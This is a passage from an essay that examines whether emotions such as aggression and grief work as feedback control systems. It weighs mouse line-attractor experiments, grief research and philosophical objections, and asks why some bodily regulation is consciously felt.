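The model contained one pattern of activity that faded much more slowly than the rest, with a time constant of more than 100 seconds. About a fifth of the neurons contributed to it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the activity averaged 0.30 while a mouse sniffed the intruder, 0.66 while he mounted it to show dominance and 0.82 while he attacked. It stayed high between attacks and took tens of seconds to fade after the researchers removed the intruder. A second intruder pushed the activity off the line, but it soon returned to almost the same point.

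The mice's behavior persists too. *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* reviews experiments in which mice attacked a second intruder sooner if it arrived shortly after the first had left. Mice also differed in how slowly the activity faded, and among 14 animals this difference accounted for 77% of the variation in time spent attacking.

A model fitted to recordings can't show that these neurons sustain the activity themselves, since they might only be following signals from elsewhere. Testing this required stimulating particular neurons under a microscope that holds the mouse's head still, so the mouse couldn't fight. In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) instead had mice watch other mice fight, which activates largely the same neurons. After removing the fighting mice, they used light to stimulate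 five neurons at a time, for two seconds at intervals of about 20 seconds.

When the five neurons belonged to the slow pattern, each pulse raised the activity, which faded only partway before the next pulse. Their effects therefore added up, though the total stopped rising after the third pulse. When the five neurons belonged to a faster pattern, the activity left the line and quickly came back. If the researchers had first moved the activity further along the line, it returned to that new position, whereas a thermostat would have brought it back to the original level.

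Stimulating a single neuron in the slow pattern also raised the activity of others in it. Across eight mice, the strength of these connections accounted for 87% of the variation in how slowly the activity faded, as the equation predicts. But connection strength didn't predict how quickly the activity rose while the mice watched a fight. Vinograd and colleagues suggest that signals from outside the region may drive the rise. If so, the experiment explains how aggression can outlast a provocation, but not how anger grows when nothing new has happened.

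The behavior of the stimulated mice also did not obviously change. The experiment shows that the brain can hold this activity at different levels, but not that raising it made the mice angry.

According to the equation, fast neurons can sustain activity for a long time only if w is set very precisely. If T is 0.1 seconds, a w of 0.999 gives the activity a time constant of 100 seconds, but a w of 0.998 gives only 50 seconds, and at a w of 1 the activity never fades. It's hard to see how a brain could set its connections so precisely. With a T of 20 seconds, a w of 0.8 also gives 100 seconds, and changing w by 0.001 shifts the result by only about half a second. Vinograd and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with more realistic simulations, in which networks needed signals lasting about 20 seconds, rather than ordinary fast ones, to match the mice. Neuropeptides, which are slow-acting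 chemical messengers, might provide such signals.

### Mating and interrupted males

*Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* reports a similar pattern in the ventromedial hypothalamus of 15 female mice, with a time constant of about 111 seconds. Activity rose over successive bouts of mating, peaked just before the male ejaculated, and then dropped immediately.

To test whether the female's neural activity needed constant stimulation, the researchers used light to activate neurons that made some of the males defensive, which stopped them from courting for one to five minutes. Natural pauses last about 14 seconds. The female's activity still stayed high for minutes. In another test, the researchers briefly inhibited neurons in the region, which pushed the activity off the line, and it returned when they stopped.

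Hormones determined whether the line attractor was there. It appeared only on days when females were receptive to males. It disappeared after the researchers removed the ovaries and came back when they injected hormones. So the body can switch this kind of persistence on and off within days. In the equation, hormones might change the strength of the feedback, the speed of the leak, or both.

But Nair and colleagues found no line attractor in the preoptic area during mating or fighting. Different neurons there became active in quick succession as a male sniffed, mounted and mated. Most of its neurons inhibit other neurons, which makes it harder for them to sustain one another's activity. The preoptic area can make an animal mate, so an emotional behavior doesn't need a line attractor in every region that controls it.

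### A puff of air in the eye

In *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience in humans and mice*, Kauvar, Richman and colleagues (2025) tested persistence in people as well as mice, using a clinical device that puffs air at the eye. Both species blinked immediately, then kept their eyes partly closed for longer. People described the puffs as unpleasant. Ketamine, a drug that can make people feel detached from their experience, left the blink intact but reduced the longer closure. People on ketamine still noticed the puffs but mostly stopped finding them unpleasant.

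Recordings from electrodes in the brain showed a similar division. A fast response to the puff spread through the brain, and a slower one followed in many regions. Ketamine shortened the slower response without blocking the fast one. In mice, which received eight puffs in a row, the slower response built up from puff to puff and took tens of seconds to fade. Besides affecting their eyes, the puffs made the mice less interested in rewards for a while.

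Kauvar and colleagues could reproduce ketamine's effect on the mice by changing only one number in a simple model, the time that the slow response takes to fade. Some arithmetic shows why this one change matters so much. Suppose that puffs come every five seconds and each adds 1 to the response. If the response has a time constant of 20 seconds, about 78% of it remains when the next puff arrives, and the total after eight puffs is

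1 + 0.78 + 0.78² + … + 0.78⁷ ≈ 3.9.

With a time constant of two seconds, each puff still has the same immediate effect, but only 8% of it remains when the next puff arrives, so the total never gets much above 1.1.

The evidence from people is weaker than that from mice. Four healthy volunteers took part without electrodes. Of the 14 epilepsy patients whose recordings were suitable for comparison, the researchers analyzed the seven whose longer eye closing decreased on ketamine and recovered afterward. This selection helps show what happens in the brain when the reaction fades, but not how often ketamine has this effect. Ketamine also does much more than shorten brain activity, so another of its effects may have made the puffs less unpleasant.

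Persistence may not be specific to emotion, either. When Kauvar and colleagues played a neutral tone to mice, it also produced a slower response, though a shorter one than the puffs did. Ketamine reduced both responses. So a lasting response in the brain isn't enough to show that an animal is having an emotion.

### What marks an emotional state?

Ten years before most of these experiments, Anderson and Adolphs (2014) proposed a way to recognize emotions in animals without having to know what the animals feel. Their paper, *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny*, defines an emotion as a state of the central nervous system that particular events trigger and that causes behavior, bodily changes and changes in thinking. They look for general features that a fly's emotional state could share with a person's, even if flies have nothing that should be called fear or anger.

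One of these features is that emotions vary in strength, and that a stronger emotion can lead to different behavior. An animal may freeze when a predator is far away and flee when it comes close. The aggression pattern fits this well, since mice sniffed at low levels of activity, mounted at intermediate levels and attacked at high ones.

Ralph Adolphs has since revised the list. His version in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* (2026) includes priority over other behavior, valence, varying strength, persistence and generalization, which means that many different events can cause the same state and the state can lead to many different actions. The sight of a tiger or a person with a gun can cause fear, which can make someone hide, run or fight. In the knee-jerk reflex, by contrast, a tap below the knee makes the leg kick and does little else. Adolphs thinks the courtship displays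 of birds are somewhere between reflexes and emotions, because they persist but tend to be all-or-nothing.

The line-attractor experiments provide good evidence of persistence and varying strength, and some evidence of generalization, because watching a fight and taking part in one produce similar activity. They don't show whether mice find the aggressive state good or bad, or whether mice consciously feel it. The definition also leaves the question of conscious feeling open. *Animal emotion* points out that Anderson and Adolphs put "subjective" in parentheses when they list the responses an emotional state causes, because they don't expect every animal to have subjective ones.

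Adolphs's classification is almost the reverse of Slime Mold Time Mold's. He excludes hunger and thirst, the clearest cases of regulation around a target, because they concern the state of the body rather than something outside it. He counts aggression, which can continue after an intruder has gone, as one of the clearest emotions.

### A different kind of loop

The experiments support the claim that feedback helps keep some emotional states going, which is different from the claim that emotions are error signals. If emotions are error signals, they should end when the problem ends, but a self-sustaining state can continue. A state can also last without feedback. Adolphs gives slow neuropeptides as one way for a state to persist, and a chemical that took 100 seconds to clear could sustain a state even with a w of zero.

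Positive and negative feedback loops can still work together. An industrial controller's integral term, for example, can use positive feedback to add up past errors. Aggression might similarly add up signs of an intruder, so that a mouse keeps fighting through short pauses until the intruder leaves. Anger would then be the accumulated sum rather than the error, and positive feedback would sustain it inside a larger negative feedback loop that keeps intruders away.

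This is a reasonable account of what aggression is for, but the recordings don't show that the larger loop exists. In solitary mice, the isolation neurons quieted promptly when a sister arrived, as expected if company corrected the error. The aggression pattern faded slowly after the intruder left, which fits activity leaking away at least as well as it fits a correction. Byrnes himself thinks a mood involves some variable in the hypothalamus or brainstem that persists for minutes to hours, but he leaves open whether that variable belongs to a loop that regulates the body.

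A time constant of 100 seconds is also far too short to explain a grudge. After ten minutes without input, less than 1% of the activity would remain. Rumination could supply more input. Suppose each memory of an insult adds 1 to a man's anger, which then fades with the same time constant. If he remembers the insult once a minute, his anger will build up to about 2.2 just after each reminder, and he can stay angry all evening. If he remembers it once an hour, each burst will fade before the next one begins.

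Researchers could test this by distracting angry people for ten minutes and then reminding them of the insult. If anger depends on this kind of buildup, it should start low and take several reminders to return to full strength. If anger is an error signal, it should return at nearly full strength with the first reminder, because nobody has made amends for the insult.

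## What could grief be regulating?

An apology can end anger over an insult, but nothing a widow does will bring back her husband. If grief is part of a feedback loop, that loop can run for years without reducing its error. Defenders of the idea answer that the loop evolved to end separations from the living, and that it keeps running after a death because nothing in it distinguishes a death from a temporary separation.

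### Attachment as a control system

In *Attachment and Loss*, published in three volumes between 1969 and 1980, the British psychiatrist John Bowlby used ideas from control engineering to explain why young children stay near the people who look after them. A toddler in a park wanders away from her mother, glances back, and returns when the gap gets too large. If the mother stands up to leave, the child cries, follows or clings until they are close enough again. The distance a child tolerates shrinks when she is tired or frightened.

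A child's attachment to a caregiver is one of the better candidates for an emotional control loop. The controlled variable is how near and available the caregiver is. The child senses it by looking and listening, and brings it back toward the target by crying and following. Researchers can apply Powers's test by having the caregiver walk away and seeing whether the child closes the distance.

Bowlby and his colleague James Robertson studied young children living apart from their parents in hospitals and nurseries. The children first protested by crying and searching, then became quiet and despairing, and eventually seemed detached, even when their parents visited. Bowlby thought bereaved adults react in a related way. After a period of numbness, they yearn and search for the dead person, then fall into despair, and slowly reorganize their lives.

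On this account, yearning is the error and searching is the output. This explains why grieving people often watch for signs that the dead person is nearby, which *An evolutionary account of vigilance in grief* lists as a common symptom. Watching makes sense when someone is missing, though not when they have died. The paper also describes theories in which grief is a by-product of a separation response that helped our ancestors reunite. If 99 of every 100 long absences end in reunion for those who keep looking, an animal that gave up early would avoid some grief but lose many partners who were still alive.

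Despair is harder to explain. A simple feedback loop keeps responding for as long as the error remains, as a thermostat keeps the furnace running in a house with no roof. Bowlby's loop therefore needs a second mechanism that reduces crying and searching after enough failures. Such a mechanism would be useful, since both use energy and attract predators. But despair would then be a response to the loop's failure, not its error signal, because the error is as large as ever.

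### Separation distress

Panksepp's experiments suggest how company might satisfy such a loop. Young animals cry when they lose contact with their mother or companions, and he produced similar cries by stimulating certain areas deep in the brain. Small doses of opioids such as morphine quieted isolated puppies, guinea pigs and chicks. He concluded that company soothes an animal partly by releasing the brain's own opioids, so that separation is a little like drug withdrawal.

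Giving opioids to a lone puppy to quiet it resembles giving isolated mice the soft tunnel that partly satisfied them. Both seem to make the animal feel less isolated while it is still alone. But opioids also dull pain, so a drugged puppy might just be less upset about everything.

In *A Biopsychosocial Approach to Grief, Depression, and the Role of Emotional Regulation* (2021), Peña-Vargas, Armaiz-Peña and Castro-Figueroa follow Panksepp's tradition in calling grief a primary emotion. But the separation cries he studied stop soon after a reunion, and an isolated chick will often settle down with any other chick. Human grief lasts much longer and is for a particular person.

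Longer separations in pair-bonding animals are a closer comparison to grief. *Neuroimaging of human and non-human animal emotion and affect* describes male titi monkeys that were socially separated for two weeks. Their brains used less glucose overall, while oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, rose in the fluid around the brain. The researchers interpreted the rise as a sign that the monkeys wanted company. Both changes fit an animal that is subdued but still wants contact, although a glucose scan can't show that it feels despair.

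### Learning that someone is gone

The psychologist Mary-Frances O'Connor thinks that grief persists because two streams of information in the brain conflict. In Scientific American's *Grief Is a Learning Experience*, she describes one as the memory of the deathbed or the funeral. The other comes from the attachment bond and is the assumption that the loved one is out there somewhere and will return, which lets a parent send a child off to school without panicking. This assumption does not change right away when the loved one dies, and mourners suffer when they become aware of the conflict.

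O'Connor compares this with an experiment in which a rat visited the same box every day. For a time, the box contained a blue tower. For days after the researchers removed it, certain neurons kept firing when the rat was where the tower had been. A husband or daughter matters far more than a blue tower and is part of many more predictions. A mother may keep picking up soy milk for a daughter who could not drink ordinary milk, and each time she has to learn again that her daughter is dead.

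A mourner can't reduce the distance to a dead person, but she can reduce the error in her predictions by changing them. O'Connor says changing them takes experience, not just time. If a woman spent the month after her husband's death in a coma, her grief when she woke would be the same as on the first day.

### A brain scan of yearning

The best-known evidence linking grief to reward is *Craving love?* (O'Connor, Wellisch and colleagues, 2008), a small brain-imaging study of 23 women who had lost a mother or sister to breast cancer within the past five years. Eleven had what was then called complicated grief, a long-lasting and disabling form that includes intense yearning, and twelve did not. Each woman saw pictures of the dead relative or a stranger, paired with either neutral words or words from her own story of the death.

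In both groups, reminders of the death activated regions also involved in pain. Grief-related words raised activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system, only in the women with complicated grief. Across all 23 women, those who reported more yearning showed more activity there, with a correlation of 0.42. The time since the death made no detectable difference.

O'Connor and colleagues connect this with two ideas from Bowlby. Grief might help a person detach from the dead, or it might be a protest that promotes reunion. They suggest that detachment describes ordinary grief and protest describes complicated grief, in which reminders of the dead still signal a coming reward.

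The evidence is too weak to support much of this. With 23 people, a correlation of 0.42 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.71. Yearning is also part of the definition of complicated grief, so pooling two groups that differ in accumbens activity will probably produce a correlation between that activity and yearning. The threshold for counting a region as active was lenient for a whole-brain search. Photographs of the dead relative had no overall effect on the accumbens, and the difference between the groups appeared only in the first third of the trials.

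Ratcliffe and Fernandez Velasco (2024), in *The nature of grief*, note that nobody has replicated the result. A more recent review is somewhat more favorable. According to Melville (2026), in *The neuroscience of prolonged grief*, the psychologist Richard Bryant and his colleagues found that circuits for reward, motivation and attachment were repeatedly active in people whose grief had not eased. But they concluded that there isn't yet enough data to be certain.

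Rejected lovers are a useful comparison because the person they want is still alive. *Intense, Passionate, Romantic Love* describes scans of 15 people whose partners had left them about two months earlier. Photographs of the former partner activated several parts of the reward system. So reward-related activity in mourners could come from a loop that still drives them to win the dead person back, or from love, which doesn't require them to expect a reunion.

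A behavioral test has the same ambiguity. *Metrics of Adaptation After Loss* (O'Connor) reports that widowed older adults showed a stronger tendency to approach photographs of their dead spouse than photographs of a stranger. This could be a sign of searching, but they had about as strong a tendency to approach photographs of a living loved one, whom they had no need to search for.

### A counter-reaction left behind

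The psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit offered a different explanation in *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation* (1974). They proposed that the brain answers any strong feeling with an opposite reaction, which pulls the feeling back toward neutral. This counter-reaction starts slowly, fades slowly, and gets stronger each time the original feeling recurs. If a is the pleasure of someone's company and b is the counter-reaction,

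feeling = a − b.

These invented numbers show how a marriage might go.

| Time | Pleasure of company, a | Counter-reaction, b | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weeks together | 10 | 1 | +9 |
| After ten years | 10 | 7 | +3 |
| Just after the death | 0 | 7 | −7 |
| Some months later | 0 | 3 | −3 |

The theory explains why people can take a partner for granted and still be devastated by the partner's death. In this theory the feedback loop controls feeling itself, whereas in Bowlby's it controls closeness to another person. Grief is then a correction that continues after the feeling it was correcting has gone, rather than the error or a way of getting the person back.

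O'Connor's coma example separates the two theories. If the counter-reaction weakens through disuse, a month of unconsciousness should have reduced the widow's grief before she woke, whereas it should not have if grief fades only through learning. The example is hypothetical, but something similar happens when people learn of a death late. Suppose a woman's son has worked abroad for a year, and she learns that he has died. After a year without his company, much of her counter-reaction should be gone, yet the news would presumably devastate her. Solomon and Corbit could say that phone calls and thoughts of him had kept her pleasure going. But then she loses that pleasure because she learns of his death, so the explanation has to include what she believes about her son.

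Others have used the theory to support the opposite advice about reminders. *Psychotherapy in pain management* suggests that regularly encountering reminders gradually quiets the reward system, and that people with complicated grief prevent this by avoiding reminders. This is closer to O'Connor's view than to the idea of a counter-reaction that fades when nothing provokes it.

### Widows' moods as a swinging pendulum

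If something pulls mood back to a target, mood may overshoot and swing back and forth, as temperature does with a badly designed thermostat. Bisconti, Bergeman and Boker (2004), in *Emotional Well-Being in Recently Bereaved Widows*, looked for such swings in 19 older, recently widowed women, who reported their well-being every day for three months. The researchers expected large swings that gradually shrank, and fitted an equation for a damped oscillation.

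Chow, Ram and colleagues (2005), in *Emotion as a Thermostat*, explain this kind of model. If y is how far a person's mood is from its usual level,

d²y/dt² = −ky − c(dy/dt).

The left-hand side is the acceleration of mood. The first term on the right pulls mood back toward its usual level, more strongly the further away it is. The second slows any change in mood, so the swings die down. If time is measured in days, with k = 0.8 and c = 0.1, a widow's mood swings up and down about once a week, and the swings halve in size every two weeks. If c is zero, the swings never shrink.

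The widows' well-being improved overall, and the model accounted for 77% of the variation in their data. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the model would also fit random data well. Among their methods, Bisconti and colleagues list local linear approximation, which estimates acceleration from three scores at a time. If the scores are p, q and r, the acceleration is proportional to p − 2q + r. The model also uses the middle score, q, as the level that predicts the acceleration, so an unusually good day automatically looks like the start of a pull downward. If the scores are purely random, each with a variance of 1, then p − 2q + r has a variance of 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. The q term contributes 4 of that, so the model would explain two thirds of the variation, or 67%.

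For this reason, researchers compare the real scores with shuffled ones. Bisconti and colleagues also list such a test and report that the pattern was statistically significant. So the swings are probably real, but the fit should be judged against something like 67% rather than zero.

Even if the equation fit the widows' moods perfectly, that would not show that something like a thermostat was regulating them. Notre Dame Magazine quotes Bergeman comparing the moods to a pendulum slowed by friction, and a pendulum comes to rest without sensing anything. The swings may also have causes outside the equation. A widow might feel worse every Sunday, when she used to have lunch with her husband. Another theory of bereavement, the dual-process model, holds that mourners alternate between facing the loss and getting on with practical life, and *Toward the Development of an Inventory of Daily Widowed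 Life (IDWL)* builds a questionnaire around this alternation. The alternation could produce the same swings if a widow's mood simply followed her attention.

The model also leaves out the level around which a person's mood swings. Chow and colleagues remove each person's baseline before fitting the equation, which sets everyone's target to zero. The equation can therefore describe how a widow's mood settles, but not whether it returns to where it was before her husband died.

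### How far people recover

Most people recover from the worst of grief. Carr, Wortman and Nesse (2005), in *Spousal Bereavement in Late Life*, conclude that most people are resilient after losing a spouse and often need no treatment. Science News' *Widows show third-year rebound* describes a much larger study, which began with 72,247 married and widowed women. Women widowed within the past year were in worse physical and emotional health than the married women, but three years later their mental health and social lives had improved markedly.

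Loneliness is slower to fade. *Social Isolation, Social Support, and Loneliness Profiles Before and After Spousal Death* followed 749 people whose spouses died. Three years before the death, 15–20% said they were lonely. This had risen to about 30% of women and 40% of men by the time of the death, and to about 40% of women and 50% of men about a year later. Three years after the death, loneliness was still more common than among similar people who had stayed married. In Amsterdam, Suanet and van Tilburg (2020) studied 700 widowed people over 21 years and found that the younger ones became lonelier at first but recovered better (*Is Loneliness After Widowhood Less Prevalent in Recent Times Than Decades Ago?*).

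Resilience after a spouse's death therefore depends on what one measures, as the psychologists Frank Infurna and Suniya Luthar found in research described in IOL's *When a Spouse Dies, Resilience Can Be Uneven*. This evidence doesn't fit well with a single target for well-being to which everything returns, or with a general need for company. PhillyVoice reports a German study in which 475 people lost a spouse. Their emotional loneliness rose and stayed high, and their relationships with their children did little to relieve it. Ten minutes with a sister may satisfy an isolated mouse, but a widower still misses his wife when his daughter comes to dinner. If a feedback loop is responsible, its target must be a particular person, or at least a kind of closeness that few others can provide.

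### A loop that can't succeed, or no loop at all?

Critics of the control theory can say that grief isn't aimed at correcting anything. This differs from saying that grief fails to correct the loss, which everyone accepts. A thermostat that can't keep a roofless house warm is still a control system. On the critics' view, grief is more like admiring a mountaineer's climb, which involves no attempt to change the climb.

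Asking what would end the grief doesn't help us decide between these, because an emotion can depend on a belief without being an attempt to change what the belief is about. A widow would stop grieving if her husband came back alive, as a control theorist would predict. But admiration for the mountaineer would also end if the climb turned out to be faked, and admiration isn't an attempt to change anything about the climb.

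The mourner's behavior is better evidence. Scanning a crowd for a familiar coat and listening for a key in the lock would be sensible ways to end a separation. Going over the death again and again may also be evidence. luccogzest suggests in *What is Grief and What Causes It to Endure?* that thoughts about how things might have gone differently work as error signals with nothing left to correct. But sitting quietly with a photograph, or weeping at a graveside ten years later, looks much less like an attempt to get someone back.

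A second objection involves a pill that would end grief overnight but leave all memories intact. Many mourners would probably refuse it, whereas people with headaches take aspirin. The first reply is that people also refuse to silence useful warnings. A hiker with water in her pack would be foolish to take a pill for thirst instead of drinking. But she might gladly take it if she had no hope of finding water, and mourners who refuse the grief pill are in a similar position, since they know the dead person will not come back.

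A better reply is that refusing the pill shows what people value about grief, not how grief works. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky quotes Aristotle's remark that mourning contains some pleasure because the mourner seems to see the dead person again, and adds in *From Pain to Suffering* (2005) that people may not want to forget every link to someone they love. A widow might refuse the pill out of loyalty, or because it would end the moments when her spouse seems present. Neither reason rules out an underlying control loop, but they do show that grief differs from thirst in one respect, since hardly anyone would want to stay thirsty out of loyalty.

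### Do the reasons for grief expire?

The most serious objection concerns why grief fades. In *Love and Death* (2007), the philosopher Dan Moller discusses research showing that most people recover from the death of a spouse sooner than they would have expected. He finds this welcome but also troubling, because someone who is back to normal within months may no longer be registering how much they have lost.

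Berislav Marušić turns this into a puzzle in *Do Reasons Expire?* (2018). A son grieves because his mother has died. A few years later she is still dead and her importance to him is no less, so his reason for grieving seems unchanged. Yet he grieves much less, and few people would say he is making a mistake. Most emotions don't raise this puzzle. Fear of a dog, for example, fades when the dog leaves because the danger has gone.

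Control theory can easily explain why the son's grief fades. His brain has changed a target or a prediction, or it now responds less strongly. But none of these changes would give him a reason to think the loss had become less sad. A man who gets used to the smell of gas in his kitchen has also adapted, but he would be wrong to conclude that the leak had stopped. If grief is partly a way of appreciating a loss, a theory that explains only why grief rises and falls leaves out whether the grief is right.

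A control theorist can accept that physiology may explain how grief fades but can't justify its fading. That is reasonable, but it gives up part of the claim that grief is an error signal. When an error signal fades although the error remains, the sensor or the comparator is usually faulty, yet most people don't think anything is wrong with a man who has stopped weeping for his mother.

Other philosophers look for a reason that does change. In *Grief* (2022), Michael Cholbi argues that people grieve for those in whom they have invested their identity. A death transforms the relationship and forces the mourner to work out who she is now. Her grief can properly end when she has done this, although the person is still dead.

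Ratcliffe and Fernandez Velasco hold the related view that grief is a long process, and that feeling it for only a moment makes as little sense as playing chess for only a moment. The dead person was part of the mourner's habits, plans and surroundings, such as the sofa where they sat and the café where they met on Sundays. She can accept in an instant that he has died, but her life takes much longer to adjust, and grief is the process of bringing it into line with what she has accepted.

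This sounds like O'Connor's theory, and a control theorist could adopt it. The error would be the mismatch between the death and the way the mourner still lives, and she can reduce that mismatch. But Ratcliffe and Fernandez Velasco don't think this covers everything. A mourner may also grieve for what the dead person has lost, such as the chance to see a grandchild, and she can't change that by rearranging her own life. They also object to explaining the process by what happens inside one brain, because much of the regulation comes from friends, rituals and work.

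### Changing the target

The most promising reply to all these objections is that a regulator may revise its target. Fever, for example, raises the body's target temperature, and in Jin's theory sadness occurs when someone lowers a goal. If a mourner's attachment system stopped requiring her husband's presence, it would no longer have an error to correct, even though he had not returned.

The revision would be slow because there is no single target to change. Minsky points out that the links between two people are too widely spread for the mind to erase them all at once. Suppose that each disappointed expectation, such as waking to an empty bed, weakens a widow's expectation of her husband's return by 1%. Halving that expectation would take 69 disappointments. A widow who is disappointed three times a day would reach that point in 23 days. One who avoids his chair, his friends and his side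 of the wardrobe, and so is disappointed only once a week, would need about 16 months.

The widow could also keep the target and change what satisfies it. Many bereaved people feel that their bond with the dead continues, and they talk to a photograph or visit a grave. Ratcliffe and Fernandez Velasco note that such bonds can support a mourner or prolong her grief. In control terms, the widow still wants closeness, but a different kind of contact now counts as close.

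The reply explains nothing if its defenders infer a revised target whenever grief declines and an unrevised one whenever it persists. They need to measure the target separately from the grief. They could record how often a widower sets the table for two, reaches for the phone to call his wife, or mistakes footsteps on the stairs for hers. If the reply is right, his yearning should decline as these habits do.

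Yearning may behave this way even if sorrow doesn't. A woman who hasn't expected her husband home for ten years has no false prediction left to correct, yet she can still be deeply sad on their anniversary. She might be sad because a small part of the old loop remains, but it is at least as natural to say that she is sad because he is dead. *Desire thinking as a cognitive mechanism of yearning after bereavement* calls yearning the most common reaction to loss, so a control theory limited to yearning would still explain a good deal of grief.

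### When grief doesn't ease

About one in 20 bereaved people still feel intense yearning and pain well beyond six months, according to Neuroscience News' *Why Some Brains Are Biologically Unable to Process Loss*. Psychiatrists now call this prolonged grief disorder. Bryant says that it isn't a different type of grief and that the person is "stuck," but the theories differ on what is stuck.

| Account | Why the grief persists | What should reduce it |
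|---|---|---|
| Attachment loop | The target still includes the dead person | Experiences that contradict the expectation of return |
| Opponent process | Vivid daydreams keep renewing the counter-reaction | Fewer daydreams and reminders |
| Damped oscillation | The damping is too weak | Anything that steadies mood |
| Fitting response | The loss still matters as much, and life has not grown around it | New roles and relationships, even if no false expectation changes |

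There is some evidence for most of these. Shear and colleagues, whose theory Smith (2022) summarizes, attribute prolonged grief to a mismatch between the death and a mental picture of the person as still available. This is close to the attachment account. Diminich and Bonanno (2014) cite studies that link more extreme emotional reactions with longer grief, as weak damping would predict, although weak damping would not describe a person whose misery stays at one level. O'Connor says that isolation and a lack of social support predict prolonged grief. During the COVID-19 pandemic, when restrictions kept mourners apart, more people described their grief as frozen. Ratcliffe and Fernandez Velasco take this as a sign that grief needs other people in order to change. These reports also fit O'Connor's theory, because someone confined to her home has fewer experiences that would teach her the person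 is gone.

Brain scans taken at a single time can't settle whether the attachment loop causes grief because, as O'Connor acknowledges, people with prolonged grief might have had a more responsive nucleus accumbens before anyone died. In *Emotion regulation in prolonged grief disorder in later life*, Hwang, Blair and colleagues (2026) plan to follow bereaved older adults over time, which researchers have rarely done with brain imaging. If grief eases because a target changes, reward-related responses to the dead person and habits of expecting them should fall before or along with yearning. If people recover while those responses stay the same, the attachment loop will look less like the cause of grief and more like a lasting effect of love.

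## Why is some regulation felt and some not?

Grief hurts, whatever it regulates, but most of the body's regulation doesn't feel like anything. The body keeps copper in the blood within narrow limits and constantly adjusts heart rate to steady blood pressure, and healthy people rarely notice either. Yet a person who can't breathe feels an air hunger that makes it hard to think about anything else. All of these involve feedback, so feedback alone can't explain why only some of them are felt.

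### Errors that drive behavior

Slime Mold Time Mold argues that regulation is felt when it requires behavior. The body regulates copper internally, through processes that may not involve the brain, whereas thirst makes an animal get up and find water.

Breathing doesn't fit this answer well. When carbon dioxide rises in the blood, deeper breathing corrects the error, and an observer can see the ribs move. But people breathe all night and most of the day without feeling any need for air. Similarly, someone standing in a queue sways slightly, and their leg muscles correct each sway without them feeling that they are about to fall.

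Slime Mold Time Mold could say that only voluntary actions count as behavior. They already note that sweating may not qualify, although it corrects the same error as opening a window. This restriction would exclude ordinary breathing and balance, but people usually understand a voluntary action as one that someone consciously chooses, so the test for consciousness would be circular. Their other formulation is more obviously circular because it requires the error to be in conscious awareness.

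### The arthropod that freezes

In their essay on animal welfare, Slime Mold Time Mold use control systems to argue that many animals have feelings. They think it may be impossible to find out whether animals are conscious, so they ask instead whether animals feel fear and pain.

We can't observe another person's fear directly. We infer it from their similar body and from their behavior, which in similar circumstances is much like ours when we are afraid. Slime Mold Time Mold argue that a cow probably also has a governor for danger, with an error that grows as danger grows and drives similar behavior. They see little reason to accept the inference for people but reject it for cows, though they admit that they can't prove it.

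For animals less like us, they think the answer depends on whether the animal controls danger or only reacts to it. They imagine an arthropod that freezes when someone walks by. It looks terrified, but experiments show that it freezes for exactly 2.5 seconds whenever a shadow passes over it, and that no other threat affects it. They conclude that it has a fixed response with no feedback loop and no error, and so probably feels nothing like fear.

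A more demanding experiment could test whether the freezing is fixed by leaving the shadow overhead for ten seconds, or by bringing it closer whenever the animal stops moving. An animal that controls danger should stay still longer when the shadow lingers and try something else when freezing brings the shadow closer.

Even if the freezing is a fixed response, the arthropod may still feel something. A person's startle at a loud bang may also be open-loop, but it feels like something. Slime Mold Time Mold could reply that the bang also triggers a fear governor, which the arthropod lacks. One reader of the essay similarly noted that people feel phantom limb pain even though the response seems wrong for their present situation. The reader added that one automatic response doesn't show that an animal has only automatic responses.

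Another reader pointed out that plants also control things. When the water around its roots becomes saltier, a plant steps up its defenses and keeps its salt level steady, much as a thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady. Few biologists think plants are conscious. Byrnes asks whether Slime Mold Time Mold would extend moral concern to a thermostat with a bimetallic strip. He doesn't accept that a feedback loop implies any capacity to suffer.

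Slime Mold Time Mold can answer that plants and thermostats lack the brain structures that cows share with people. This is a good answer, but it makes their argument about cows depend on similar brains as well as similar control. When they extend the argument to any creature "using the same algorithms to accomplish the same thing," they rely on control alone, and plants become a counterexample. They also say that almost all multicellular organisms have a nervous system, which overlooks plants and fungi. So their argument is fairly strong for mammals and much weaker for clams.

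### The reaction and the feeling of it

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio separates the body's regulating reactions from the experience of them. He calls the reactions action programs, which are inborn sets of changes in organs, muscles and attention that protect or restore the body's balance. They include drives such as hunger and thirst, which serve basic needs, and emotions such as fear and sadness, which usually begin with something outside the body. He defines feelings as mental experiences of the body's state.

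| Trigger | Action program | Feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Blood that is too concentrated | Dry mouth, less loss of water in urine | Thirst |
| The sight of a bear | Faster heartbeat and breathing, adrenaline, a frightened face | Fear |
| Bad news | Tears, slower breathing, a sad face | Sadness |

On this view, people use "fear" for both an action program and a feeling, and the program can happen without the feeling. The action program is part of a feedback loop, because the brain starts it when it detects a disturbance and stops it when the disturbance has gone. The feeling is the person's experience of what is happening in the body. Powers also thought feelings were perceptions of the body's preparations, but he counted them as part of the emotion.

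Damasio's distinction raises the question of when a change in the body produces a feeling. He thinks the brain keeps maps of the body's internal state and can use them to correct problems without the person feeling anything. He suggests that the strength of the signal matters. A slight disturbance activates few nerve fibers and may need no correction, a moderate one sets off automatic corrections, and a large one also becomes conscious, which lets the person act on it. He adds that the person has to be awake enough, and that scientists haven't fully identified the conditions for feeling.

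This fits breathing fairly well. A small rise in carbon dioxide deepens breathing without the person noticing, while a large one causes air hunger. The feeling depends on the strength of the signal rather than the level of danger. A pilot who loses oxygen at high altitude can pass out without feeling short of breath, because the urge to breathe depends mainly on carbon dioxide, which the pilot is still breathing out.

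But signal strength doesn't explain why different variables have such different thresholds. A mild itch is hard to ignore, whereas the reflex that steadies blood pressure responds every time someone stands up, usually without any feeling. Damasio thinks feelings teach animals which conditions disturb the body and how to correct them, which may help explain the difference. Someone can learn to avoid the plant that made them itch, but our ancestors could have done little about the copper in their blood even if they had felt it. This explains why feeling copper would have been useless, but not how the brain turns a useful signal into a feeling.

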